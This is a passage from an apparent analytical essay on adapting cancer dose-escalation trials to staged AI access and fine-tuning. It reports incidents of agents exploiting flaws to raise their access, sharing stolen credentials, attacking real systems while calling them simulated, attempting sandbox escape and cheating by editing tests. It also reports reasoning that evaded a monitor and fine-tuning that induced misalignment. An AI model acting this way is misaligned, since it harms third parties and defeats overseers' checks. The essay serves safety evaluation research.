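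These incidents also undermine the trial model's assumption that each subject receives the dose the investigator assigned. In Anthropic's tests, a configuration error gave the agents more access than the evaluators intended. OpenAI's agents raised their own level by exploiting software flaws. An admissible set can't prevent either problem, because it limits only the level the evaluator assigns. But the evaluator can check what access each run really had and count any unauthorised increase as a harmful outcome.

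### Many runs, few independent results

The sample-size formula assumes that runs don't affect each other. At OpenAI, agents that should have worked separately used the shared server as a message board to exchange stolen credentials and attack methods. A later run could then be more dangerous than an earlier one at the same level. Anthropic saw a weaker sign of the same problem when Opus 4.7 found user accounts, probably left by other runs, inside the company it attacked.

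Runs can also be dependent without any contact, because evaluators often repeat the same prompts. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 60 prompts 50 times and sees no harmful outcome in 3,000 runs. If a given prompt either always causes the failure or never does, the 50 repetitions give no more information than one run. The evaluator then has 60 independent results, which show only that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 4.9% of such prompts cause the failure.

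Most cases are less extreme. If ρ is the correlation between two results on the same prompt and m is the number of repetitions, n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With ρ = 0.2, the 3,000 runs are worth about 278, not quite enough for a limit of 1%. Running 3,000 different prompts once each would be far more informative.

The harmful outcomes of 2026 came in clusters. Anthropic initially found six harmful runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, and four came from a single scenario. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models from Anthropic and OpenAI in its tests. The researchers linked all 19 to "a few connected behaviors", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

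The choice of tasks can matter more than the number of runs. Six of 141,006 runs were harmful, or about 1 in 23,500. But when Anthropic built a simulated exercise to reproduce the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The exercise had no solution within the permitted scope, and an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Impossible tasks played a large part at OpenAI too. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A harm rate therefore applies only to a particular intensity level and mix of tasks, so the evaluator has to choose a mix that resembles real use.

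Fine-tuning adds another form of dependence, because all the tests at a level share one model. Each level needs its own training run, so Kaplan's eleven doses of harmful answers required eleven trained models. The evaluator can then test each model thousands of times. Cohorts are therefore large and levels few, and an adaptive algorithm makes perhaps five or ten decisions about which model to train next. But training again on the same data may produce a model that behaves differently, and thousands of tests on the first model can't reveal this. An evaluator would need to train several models at the levels closest to the limit.

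### Harm that nobody records

The trial model assumes that the investigator sees every toxicity, but AI developers can discover incidents late. According to Forlini, OpenAI added four June cases to its list in October and had learned of three of them only in August or September. Anthropic found its fourth incident only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts.

Automatic monitoring also has weaknesses. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

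An evaluator needs more runs when the monitor misses some harm. If the monitor catches half of all harmful runs, a true harm rate of 0.001 looks like 0.0005. The evaluator then needs 5,990 runs with no detected harm instead of 2,995, and also needs to know what fraction of harmful runs the monitor misses.

### A model that recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently when a task looks like a test, whereas a drug has the same effect on a patient's body inside and outside a trial. The usual concern is that a model will behave better under evaluation and so appear safer than it is.

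Anthropic found the opposite pattern in its simulated exercise. In every run where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, its written reasoning described the situation as at least partly fake. In 76% of those runs, the reasoning described the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it described the infrastructure as real but the people or accounts Mythos 5 met as bots or actors. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs respectively, and only after describing the environment as a simulation.

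The effect on a measured harm rate depends on how often the model takes its surroundings for a test:

harm rate = s × h_test + (1 − s) × h_real

Here s is the share of runs that the model treats as tests, h_test is its harm rate on those runs, and h_real is its harm rate on the rest. Suppose h_test is 5% and h_real is 0.1%, and the model treats 90% of test runs and 10% of real tasks as tests. The evaluator measures a 4.5% harm rate, but users experience 0.6%. If the values of h_test and h_real are swapped, the evaluator measures 0.6% and users experience 4.5%. More test runs can't correct this error, because they only measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

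A model that takes more risks in apparent tests can still be dangerous in real use, because it may misidentify a real system as a simulated one. Mythos 5 did so in its written reasoning throughout the real incident.

An evaluator can't rely on that reasoning to show what the model has recognised. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm more often but continued the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer. The problem may be growing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, can reveal about possible misbehaviour.

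A better approach is to change the cues and see whether the harm rate changes. Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident with four versions of the evidence:

| Evidence added to the transcript | Runs in which the model acted against the real target |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice that access is not permitted | 23% |
| An explicit note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

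Signs that the model lacked permission changed its behavior a lot, while signs that the target was real made almost no difference. An evaluator could run a similar check at each intensity level. If more realistic surroundings change the harm rate, the sandbox result predicts live use poorly.

### Results that expire

Investigators can rely on a phase I result as long as the drug stays the same. AI developers often replace a model within months, and the new version can have a very different harm rate. Anthropic ran eight of its models through the simulated capture-the-flag exercise and through coding tasks that the models could not complete without testing or breaking the limits of a simulated sandbox.

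| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag runs | Attempt to escape the sandbox in coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact order, because the results depend on details of the automated auditor. The largest differences are still hard to dismiss, and they don't follow a simple trend. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, severely harmful actions became more common while escape attempts became rarer.

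Small changes in training can matter too. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries. It trained a second version without those tasks and penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

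An evaluator can reuse an old result by discounting it. If each old run gets a tenth of the weight of a new one, 2,995 clean runs on the previous version count as about 300, and the new version needs about 2,700 more. The evaluator can't estimate this weight from data before testing the new version, and the changes in the table give little reason to choose a high one.

The shape of the old model's harm curve may be more useful than its height. An evaluator could use the old harm rates as starting guesses for the new model, as the CRM uses physicians' guesses, and keep a wide prior on β₀ so that the whole curve can move up or down. If monotonicity holds, the first level to retest is the old model's highest safe level.

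Retesting can be slow when tasks are long. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. At that length, 2,995 runs at just one level would take 12 to 42 days with 100 running at once.

### How developers raise access now

Developers already widen access in stages, but mostly by judgement. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a small group of companies to help them find software vulnerabilities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. This is closer to a phased release than to dose escalation, and it depends on keeping everyone outside the group from using the model. Anthropic soon investigated a report of unauthorised access through an outside contractor's systems.

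OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach is more like dose escalation. As of late August, OpenAI was keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to assess the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. Its post gives no harm rate that the smaller runs must stay below before the large one can begin, but it does give a stopping rule. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic has installed monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

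Companies that deploy agents have begun to define ladders of their own. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, set out five levels of permitted autonomy for use at ExxonMobil:

1. The agent carries out a single task when a person calls it.
2. It gives advice, and people act on it.
3. It carries out several steps under supervision, with approval, a way to undo each action or some other means of limiting the damage.
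4. It pursues a goal within fixed constraints, without approval for each step.
5. It makes and carries out decisions under a general policy.

The agent's technical ability sets the highest level it could receive. Reviewers then use the company's risk questionnaires to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it isn't. If even level 1 is too risky, the company should redesign the application before deploying it. Reviewers assess the risks in advance, whereas a dose-finding trial counts harmful outcomes at each level.

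*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a progression that is closer to a trial. An agent first gives recommendations, then works jointly with people, then performs limited tasks under review, and finally operates more independently under auditable rules. It should move up only after demonstrating that it is reliable and safe. The paper illustrates the progression with an agent that answers customers' emails, but does not test it. If the limit were one harmful outcome in 1,000 tasks, such an agent would need to complete about 3,000 independent tasks at a stage without a harmful outcome to show that the stage is safe.

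## Why would harm rise with intensity?

Most of the methods described so far assume monotonicity, meaning that harm never falls as the level rises. In medicine, a physical explanation and some data support this assumption. For AI systems, an evaluator can prove it for certain measures of harm, but not for the average harm rate of a system that chooses its own actions, which is what these methods usually estimate.

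### Why a larger dose does more damage

Chemotherapy drugs damage both tumours and healthy tissue. A larger dose damages more of each, so the risk of a serious side effect rises with the dose.

O'Quigley and Zohar (2006), in *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies*, describe a strict version of the assumption, in which each patient has a threshold and would have a dose-limiting toxicity at that dose or any higher one. Suppose three patients have thresholds at doses 2, 4 and 5. None of them would have a toxicity at dose 1, one would at doses 2 and 3, two would at dose 4, and all three would at dose 5. With more patients, the share who have a toxicity rises in smaller steps and approaches a smooth curve.

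Dose finding assumes only that the risk of toxicity rises with dose, as Lee points out, not that every patient does worse on a higher dose. If 5% of patients reacted badly only to the low dose and 20% only to the high dose, the average risk would still rise, even though the first group would be better off with the high dose.

Brock, Homer and colleagues (2021), in *Is more better?*, checked the assumption that toxicity rises with dose against 115 papers on cancer trials. They fitted each of 155 dose series with a curve that could rise, fall or stay flat. In every class of treatment, most curves rose, and the few exceptions were flat or fell modestly.

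This evidence is weaker than it looks, because investigators raise the dose when they see little toxicity and stop when they see a lot. If every dose had the same 20% risk of toxicity and investigators kept raising the dose until the first cohort with a toxicity, they would see no toxicity at any dose except the last. Toxicity would seem to rise with dose even though the risk was constant. Brock and colleagues acknowledge that their finding may be partly self-fulfilling for this reason. An evaluator who raises the intensity of an AI intervention in the same way can't take the resulting harm rates as confirmation that harm rises with intensity.

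### Exceptions in pharmacology and toxicology

The argument from tissue damage doesn't cover drugs that act indirectly. Many cancer immunotherapies work through the patient's own immune cells, and *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* warns that their toxicity may not rise with dose. In one trial, investigators tested the immunotherapy nivolumab at doses from 1 to 10 mg/kg without reaching a maximum tolerated dose. A flat toxicity curve is still monotone, because harm never falls as the dose rises, but it doesn't show investigators where to stop. Aziz and colleagues note a similar problem with drugs that target particular molecules in a tumour, because these drugs may not be toxic enough to guide a trial.

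Hormones and the drugs that act on them provide clearer exceptions. *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* (Myers, Zoeller and vom Saal, 2009) reports that low doses of the breast cancer drug tamoxifen can stimulate the cancer, while high doses suppress it. One general cause of such reversals is that a little hormone can make cells produce more receptors, the molecules that detect it, while a lot can make them produce fewer.

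Toxicologists call a dose response non-monotonic if its slope changes sign somewhere in the range tested. They disagree about how common this is. *Assessing dose–response relationships for endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs)* cites a 2012 review that found many cases among chemicals that interfere with hormones. The European Food Safety Authority is more cautious. In its *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses* (More, Benford and colleagues, 2021), only ten of the 179 sets of animal data in which researchers had seen signs of non-monotonicity passed all six checks for other explanations, such as random variation or a single odd dose group. The authority still accepts that some cases are real, especially where a chemical acts through receptors. It also notes that two monotone effects can add up to a non-monotone one. With vitamins, for example, harm from deficiency falls with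 the dose while harm from poisoning rises.

Scientists disagree more sharply about hormesis, the idea that a small dose of a harmful substance has the opposite effect to a large one, often a beneficial one. Calabrese (2009), in *Hormesis*, defends an estimate that 37% of dose responses show it, because 245 of 668 cases met at least one of three criteria. Mushak (2010), in a reply also titled *Hormesis*, accepts only the criterion of statistical significance, which 74 cases met, and arrives at 11%. Calabrese objects that only 213 of the 668 cases included a significance test, and 74 out of 213 is 35%. Dividing by 213 is fairer if the tested cases are typical, but scientists may be more likely to test a result that looks unusual. Bondy (2023), in *The Hormesis Concept*, still calls the topic "somewhat divisive".

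Exceptions to monotonicity are hard to establish, partly because scientists use monotonicity to decide which effects are real. Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer (2025), in *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*, reassess a large rat study of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. One of the three works for Covestro, a plastics manufacturer. In one comparison, abnormal tissue growth was significantly more common in rats given 25, 2,500 or 25,000 micrograms per kilogram than in untreated rats, but not in rats given 250. Badding and colleagues cite this gap as one reason to doubt that the chemical was responsible. Without this kind of reasoning, scientists would mistake a lot of noise for non-monotone effects, but if they always rely on it, they will rarely find a real one. An AI evaluator can often settle such a question by doing more runs at the intensity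 that breaks the pattern.

These disputes matter less for cancer trials than for chemical safety. Regulators often test high doses of a chemical and infer that lower ones are safer, so they can miss harm that occurs only at low doses. Phase I cancer trials start at low doses, so investigators would see such harm directly.

A cell-killing drug does more damage as the dose increases. But a hormone is a signal, and the body can respond to a strong signal differently from a weak one, so harm may not always rise with the dose. An AI model also responds to the tools and instructions it receives, so hormones are probably a closer comparison for AI interventions than chemotherapy.

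### Harm that cannot fall

Some measures of harm can't fall as intensity rises, however the model behaves. Suppose each level keeps every option of the level below. Let A_k be the set of strategies available at level k, and h(a) the probability that strategy a causes harm. The worst harm a determined user could obtain is

W_k = max of h(a) over all a in A_k

The most harmful strategy at level k is still available at level k + 1, so W_{k+1} is at least as large as W_k.

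This proof holds only if the old strategies still work as they did before. If a developer adds a powerful tool and a monitor together, the monitor may block a strategy that used to succeed, and the worst case can become less harmful.

The proof also applies to the true worst case, which testers may not find. If one of ten strategies is harmful, a tester who tries five at random has a 50% chance of finding it. If the next level adds ten harmless strategies, the chance of finding it in five tries falls to 25%, so the system looks safer in testing even though it is no safer.

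The chance of at least one failure in N attempts can't fall as N grows either. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, this chance is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. Without independence the increase may be smaller, but the chance still can't go down, because any failure in the first 10 attempts is also a failure in the first 100.

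A model can therefore pass a small test and still cause harm in wide use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each query's probability of producing a harmful behaviour. It finds that the highest probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries, and uses this trend to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested.

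The formula compares shorter and longer runs of the same process, but an agent that knows it has 100 attempts may behave differently from the start than one that has 10. If having more attempts makes it more patient and its failure rate drops from 1% to 0.05% per attempt, the chance of at least one failure falls from about 10% over 10 attempts to about 5% over 100.

In fine-tuning, another measure that can't fall is the highest harm rate among the checkpoints so far. Checkpoints are copies of the model that developers save during training. If four successive checkpoints have harm rates of 2%, 5%, 3% and 1%, the measure is 2% at the first checkpoint and 5% from the second onwards. This is the right measure if a customer can stop the training at any point and keep the result, but it is a poor guide to the final model, which has a harm rate of 1%.

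### Why the average is different

In all these cases, a higher level only adds to a collection, and the measure depends on the worst item in it. An average also depends on how often the model chooses each item. If π_k(a) is the share of runs in which the model uses strategy a at level k, the average harm rate is

p_k = Σ π_k(a) h(a)

A new option can change all the shares, as in this invented example:

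| Strategy | Chance of harm | Share of runs at level 1 | Share of runs at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1% | 50% | 90% |
| Careless | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Reckless, needs the new tool | 30% | not available | 5% |
| **Worst case** | | 10% | 30% |
| **Average** | | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Worst-case harm triples while average harm falls by almost half. Thompson sampling and the CRM estimate average harm from ordinary runs, so the nested-options proof doesn't justify their assumption that it rises with intensity.

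It does provide an upper bound, because an average can't exceed the worst case. If the worst case at level k is within the limit θ, then for every lower level j

p_j ≤ W_j ≤ W_k ≤ θ

An evaluator who shows that even a determined user can't exceed the limit at level 3 has also cleared levels 1 and 2, for both ordinary and determined users. Few useful agents are likely to meet that standard when θ is small.

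### Four ways the measured rate can fall

A model often needs to be competent to cause harm, and strong fine-tuning can make it incoherent. The harm rate is the chance that the model attempts something harmful multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose that over three levels of fine-tuning, the chance of an attempt rises from 10% to 40% to 80%, while the chance that an attempt succeeds falls from 50% to 40% to 5%. The harm rate then rises from 5% to 16% before falling to 4%.

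A model may also recognise the danger and refuse. An agent asked to clear out old files might go ahead if it can delete only drafts, but check with the user if it can delete a company's accounts. In Anthropic's replays, the notice made Opus 4.7 hold back more often. It changed the evidence rather than the intensity, but a more powerful tool could make a danger just as obvious. A determined user may be able to talk the model out of refusing, so refusal offers little protection in the worst case.

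A new tool sometimes offers a safer route. A calendar reader, for example, may stop an agent from searching a whole workspace. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports a similar effect in coding agents. The agents were given tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so they could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. When they could instead stop and flag the task for a human, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The agents also received instructions on when to use the new option, which may explain part of the fall. Every method of cheating remained available, so the worst case was no better.

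Finally, harm can become harder to detect as intensity rises. In the same experiments, AI monitors caught 86–89% of cheating attempts on short programming problems but only 42–65% on larger software projects. These were different tasks rather than intensity levels of one intervention, but higher levels often let an agent do more complicated work. Suppose the true harm rate rises from 10% to 15% while the share that the monitor catches drops from 88% to 50%. The recorded rate then falls from 8.8% to 7.5%. In this case the system has become more dangerous, whereas in the other three cases the average risk does fall. An evaluator who sees recorded harm decline should therefore check whether the monitor is missing more of it before concluding that the system is safer.

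### How the mix of tasks matters

Average risk can rise with intensity even when the risk on some tasks falls. Suppose an agent handles routine tasks and faulty ones, which nobody can complete as written. At level 2 it has more tools, which cause more accidents on routine tasks, but one of them lets it report a faulty task instead of forcing a result.

| | Harm rate at level 1 | Harm rate at level 2 |
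|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 2% | 6% |
| Faulty tasks | 20% | 10% |
| Average if 20% of tasks are faulty | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| Average if 50% of tasks are faulty | 11% | 8% |

If one task in five is faulty, the average risk rises with intensity even though the risk on faulty tasks halves. If more than about 29% of tasks are faulty, the average risk falls instead. So for the same set of intensity levels, the assumption of monotone toxicity can hold for one customer and fail for another who has a larger share of faulty tasks.

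If harm rises with intensity on every type of task, average harm rises for any fixed mix of tasks, because the average is a weighted sum whose weights don't change with intensity. Conversely, if average harm rises for every possible mix, harm must rise on each type, since a mix may consist of one type alone.

The mix of tasks also has to stay the same from level to level. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in a set drawn from real software projects and on 2.9% in a set of short programming problems. If an evaluator raised the share of project tasks from 10% to 50% at a higher level, the average cheating rate would rise from about 10% to 39% even if the model behaved exactly as before on each set.

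### Combining two interventions

An evaluator may want to vary tool access and fine-tuning together. A system with more of both than another is at a higher level, but one with more tools and less fine-tuning is neither higher nor lower. The levels therefore form a partial order, meaning that only some pairs can be ranked, as with drug combinations.

Cancer researchers often face this problem. *Applying the Partial Order Continual Reassessment Method to High‐Dimensional Treatment Combinations* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of 465 phase I trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute tested combinations. Even if toxicity rises with the dose of each drug, the combinations of two drugs can be ranked from least to most toxic in two ways when each drug has two doses, and in 24,024 ways when each has four.

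Tool access alone can raise the same problem. Three tools that an evaluator can switch on or off separately give eight combinations, which have 48 possible rankings. Adding the tools one at a time makes a ladder, but it includes only four of the eight combinations.

There may also be more than one highest safe level. Suppose the limit is 5% and the harm rates are as follows:

| | No fine-tuning | Light fine-tuning | Heavy fine-tuning |
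|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Read and write | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| Administrator | 4% | 11% | 25% |

Heavy fine-tuning with read-only access is safe, but any increase in access makes it unsafe. Administrator access is also safe without fine-tuning but unsafe with any. Neither combination is more intense than the other, so the evaluator must choose between them on other grounds, such as usefulness.

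Even a partial order assumes that harm rises with the intensity of each intervention while the other stays fixed. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to use a dangerous tool properly would break this assumption. Statisticians have designs that search such grids without choosing one ranking in advance, but these designs also assume that toxicity rises with the dose of each drug.

### A test for a proposed ladder

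Before assuming that harm rises, an evaluator can work through these steps:

1. Decide what the limit applies to. For an average harm rate, skip to step 3.
2. If the limit applies to the worst a determined user could do, check that each level keeps every option of the level below, working as before. If it applies to the chance of any failure, check that a higher level only continues the same process for longer. If the check succeeds, harm can't fall and the test is over.
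3. List everything that changes between levels, including instructions, monitors and tasks. Hold fixed whatever isn't part of the intervention. Wording alone can outweigh intensity: stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of ImpossibleBench tasks from 92% to 1%.
4. Check that no level takes away or replaces part of the one below. If one does, the two levels have no obvious order.
5. For each type of task, ask whether a higher level could make the model incoherent, prompt it to refuse, give it a safer route or hide harm from the monitor. If any of these is plausible, treat monotonicity as a hypothesis to test in a sandbox.

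The tool ladder from calendar reading to administrator rights passes step 2 for a determined user if the old tools still work as before. For the average rate, it reaches step 5 but fails there because a new tool could offer a safer route. Kaplan's ladder of harmful training answers can't pass step 2 because each dose produces a different model. It passes steps 3 and 4 because only the share of harmful answers changes, but a model might refuse more often when the bad examples are blatant. Gringras's scaffolding ladder fails at step 4 because a critic replaces a tool loop.

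## What do measurements on AI systems show?

Evaluators can measure whether harm rises with intensity even if they can't prove that it must. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 recorded harmful behaviour at three or more intensities of one intervention. Most of the researchers wanted to show that the intervention can cause harm, not to find the highest safe level, so they tested high intensities and left wide gaps between the low ones.

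### The share of harmful training data

Many of these studies examine emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns harmful behaviour in one narrow area also behaves badly in unrelated ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, with 6,000 questions per field. They asked each model 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and scored the answers for malicious intent and for promoting illegal or unethical acts. Wrong advice in any field produced misalignment, but correct advice did not. When the training data mixed correct and incorrect answers, the misalignment depended on the share of incorrect ones.

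In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) measured the effects of such a mixture. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small model that accepts images as well as text, on 1,500 examples. The harmful examples expressed racial stereotypes about people in photographs. They then tested the model on 250 unrelated questions about images, collecting three answers to each. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment. Gulati and Raval took the worst of the three scores for each question and averaged these across all the questions.

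The original model scored 1.4. The score was 39.1 with 10% harmful examples and 70.7 with 100%, so the first tenth of the harmful data causes more than half of the total increase. The paper also tests 25%, 50% and 75%, and describes the whole curve as rising with diminishing returns.

There are two reasons to doubt how steep that first step is. The original model had no fine-tuning, so the step from 1.4 to 39.1 combines the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of the harmful examples. The figure for 10% may also be a copying error, since Gulati and Raval report exactly the same result, 39.12 ± 1.51, in a different experiment that used only harmful examples.

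That other experiment varied the rank in LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original model unchanged. A higher rank adds more trainable parameters. The score rose from 39.1 at rank 8 to 70.7 at rank 128, then only to 71.4 at rank 256. The last two scores differ by less than their margins of error, so the curve has flattened by that point.

The kind of question mattered as much as the rank. On 150 questions without images, the rank-8 model scored only 1.2, close to the original model's score, so an evaluator who tested with text alone would have judged rank 8 harmless.

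These scores measure severity, not harm rates. An average of 39 could mean that every answer is mildly bad or that 39% of them are as bad as possible, and only the second is a rate that an evaluator could compare with θ. Taking the worst of three answers also raises the curve, although Gulati and Raval found the same upward trend when they averaged the three.

Training data can also vary in how blatantly wrong it is. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared models trained on correct advice, subtly wrong advice and obviously wrong advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor. Misalignment was absent with correct advice, highest with subtly wrong advice and slightly lower with obviously wrong advice. The relationship is therefore not monotone, but the scoring may explain the drop at the last step, because models trained on the obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which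 the researchers classed as incoherent and replaced with new samples.

### More training

Longer training on a bad objective seems to increase harm, at least at first. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and misalignment grew as training went on. Later checkpoints also became more incoherent, so for each run the researchers chose the latest checkpoint with less than 5% incoherent answers. Their comparison therefore can't show whether misalignment declines with further training.

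The increase may also show up late in sampled answers. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona", in all the misaligned models they examined. In some cases, this pattern predicted that a training procedure would cause misalignment before any appeared in answers to the test questions.

More fine-tuning can reduce misalignment if the data is good. After fine-tuning on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, training on 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment. The amount of fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to order intensity levels unless the evaluator also holds the data constant.

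Even good training data can increase harmful answers. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 5,400 examples of secure code as a control. The original model gave no coherent harmful answers to two sets of harmful requests, but the fine-tuned model gave them to 9.9% of the first set and 15% of the second. Fine-tuning on insecure code instead gave rates of 19.8% and 28.7%, so secure code produced about half of the apparent effect of insecure code.

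This result is compatible with OpenAI's because the two teams measured different harms. Wang and colleagues mostly asked ordinary questions and looked for malice, while Cao and colleagues made harmful requests and checked whether the model complied. Fine-tuning could make a model refuse harmful requests less often without making it malicious.

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of test can matter. They fine-tuned four models on answers that were appropriate in their own setting, such as choosing farm animals by sex for breeding, and the models then applied the same reasoning to people. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from one of the models, Llama-3-8B, before and after this training.

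| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 3.4% | 51.1% |
| Privacy | 2.2% | 7.6% |
| General questions for emergent misalignment | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Physical safety | 20.9% | 11.7% |

The same training raised harm fifteenfold on one test and nearly halved it on another. The tests of gender equality, privacy and physical safety have 1,000 questions each, so the changes on them are too large to be due to chance. The model still looks almost unchanged on the general questions, which many researchers use to detect misalignment.

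Bakman and colleagues also tried to fix a similar privacy problem by adding between 500 and 4,000 general safety examples to 1,000 training examples. Misalignment stayed high in all four models and did not fall steadily as they added more safety examples. Safe examples from the privacy domain worked much better. A developer who treats the amount of safety data as a dose can't assume that a larger dose makes the model safer.

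### Steering strength

Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to some trait, then add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model is running. This multiple, the steering strength, is a natural intensity level because researchers can raise it in steps as small as they like.

Cao and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-27B along a direction derived from fine-tuning on insecure code. They tested five steering strengths on the same 313 harmful requests. An automated judge scored each answer for harm and coherence, and only answers that were both harmful and coherent counted as misaligned.

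| Steering strength | Coherent harmful answers | Share of all 313 answers | Share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 27 | 8.6% | at least 8.6% |
| 2.5 | 117 | 37.4% | at least 37.4% |
| 3 | 40 | 12.8% | 63% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 of 4 |

The share of all answers that are harmful peaks at strength 2.5 and then falls. Chance can't explain the fall, because the 95% interval is about 32–43% at strength 2.5 and 9–17% at strength 3. But at strength 3 only 63 of the 313 answers are coherent, and at strength 5 only four are. Many of the others are repeated markers or nearly empty text. Cao and colleagues warn that the decline "should not be interpreted as recovery of safe behavior".

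### How coherence filters shape the curve

The two percentage columns differ because they treat incoherent answers differently. If c is the share of answers that are coherent and g is the share of coherent answers that are harmful, then

harm rate over all answers = c × g

If incoherent answers count as harmless, the measured rate of harmful answers is c × g, where c is the share of answers that are coherent and g is the share of coherent answers that are harmful. At strength 3, c is 20% and g is 63%, so the measured rate is about 13%. This rate must fall towards zero once the model stops making sense. OpenAI's researchers instead replaced incoherent answers with new samples, which measures g alone.

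In Cao and colleagues' data, g rises from 0.3% at strength 1 to 63% at strength 3. The data are too sparse to show how g changes beyond that. At strength 5, all four coherent answers were harmless, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any true value of g up to 53%. Getting 313 coherent answers at that strength would take roughly 24,500 attempts.

Some researchers avoid the problem by limiting the intensity. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o, they used the strongest setting at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Within that range c is at least 0.9, so c × g and g differ by at most a tenth and the filter can't change the curve much. But the results then describe only the lower part of the ladder.

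Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty and compassion while its instructions told it to be dishonest or dismissive, so here a stronger intervention was supposed to reduce harm. They also restricted their settings, picking ones that kept at least 90% of the model's normal coherence. Across their three steering methods, the best settings raised honesty to between 62 and 77 out of 100. When they steered towards compassion by adding a fixed amount everywhere, high strengths in later layers severely damaged coherence.

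The two teams also define coherence differently. Herbster and colleagues score only fluency, structure and grammar, while Cao and colleagues also ask whether the answer fits the question. A fluent but irrelevant answer passes the first test but may fail the second, so the teams could draw different curves from the same answers.

Choosing the wrong filter can reverse an evaluator's decision about a level. Suppose θ is 1%, which requires 299 runs with no harmful outcome or 473 with one. Strength 5 would pass because none of its 313 answers was harmful, even though it produces gibberish. Strength 1 left every answer coherent but would fail because one was harmful.

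One solution is to count an answer as a failure if it is either harmful or incoherent. The failure rate is then 0.3% at strength 1, 93% at strength 3 and 99% at strength 5. This definition suits an evaluator who wants a level that is both safe and usable. It is also more cautious for an agent with tools, since a garbled command can delete a file. An evaluator interested only in harm could record incoherence separately and report both curves.

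### Why steering curves can peak

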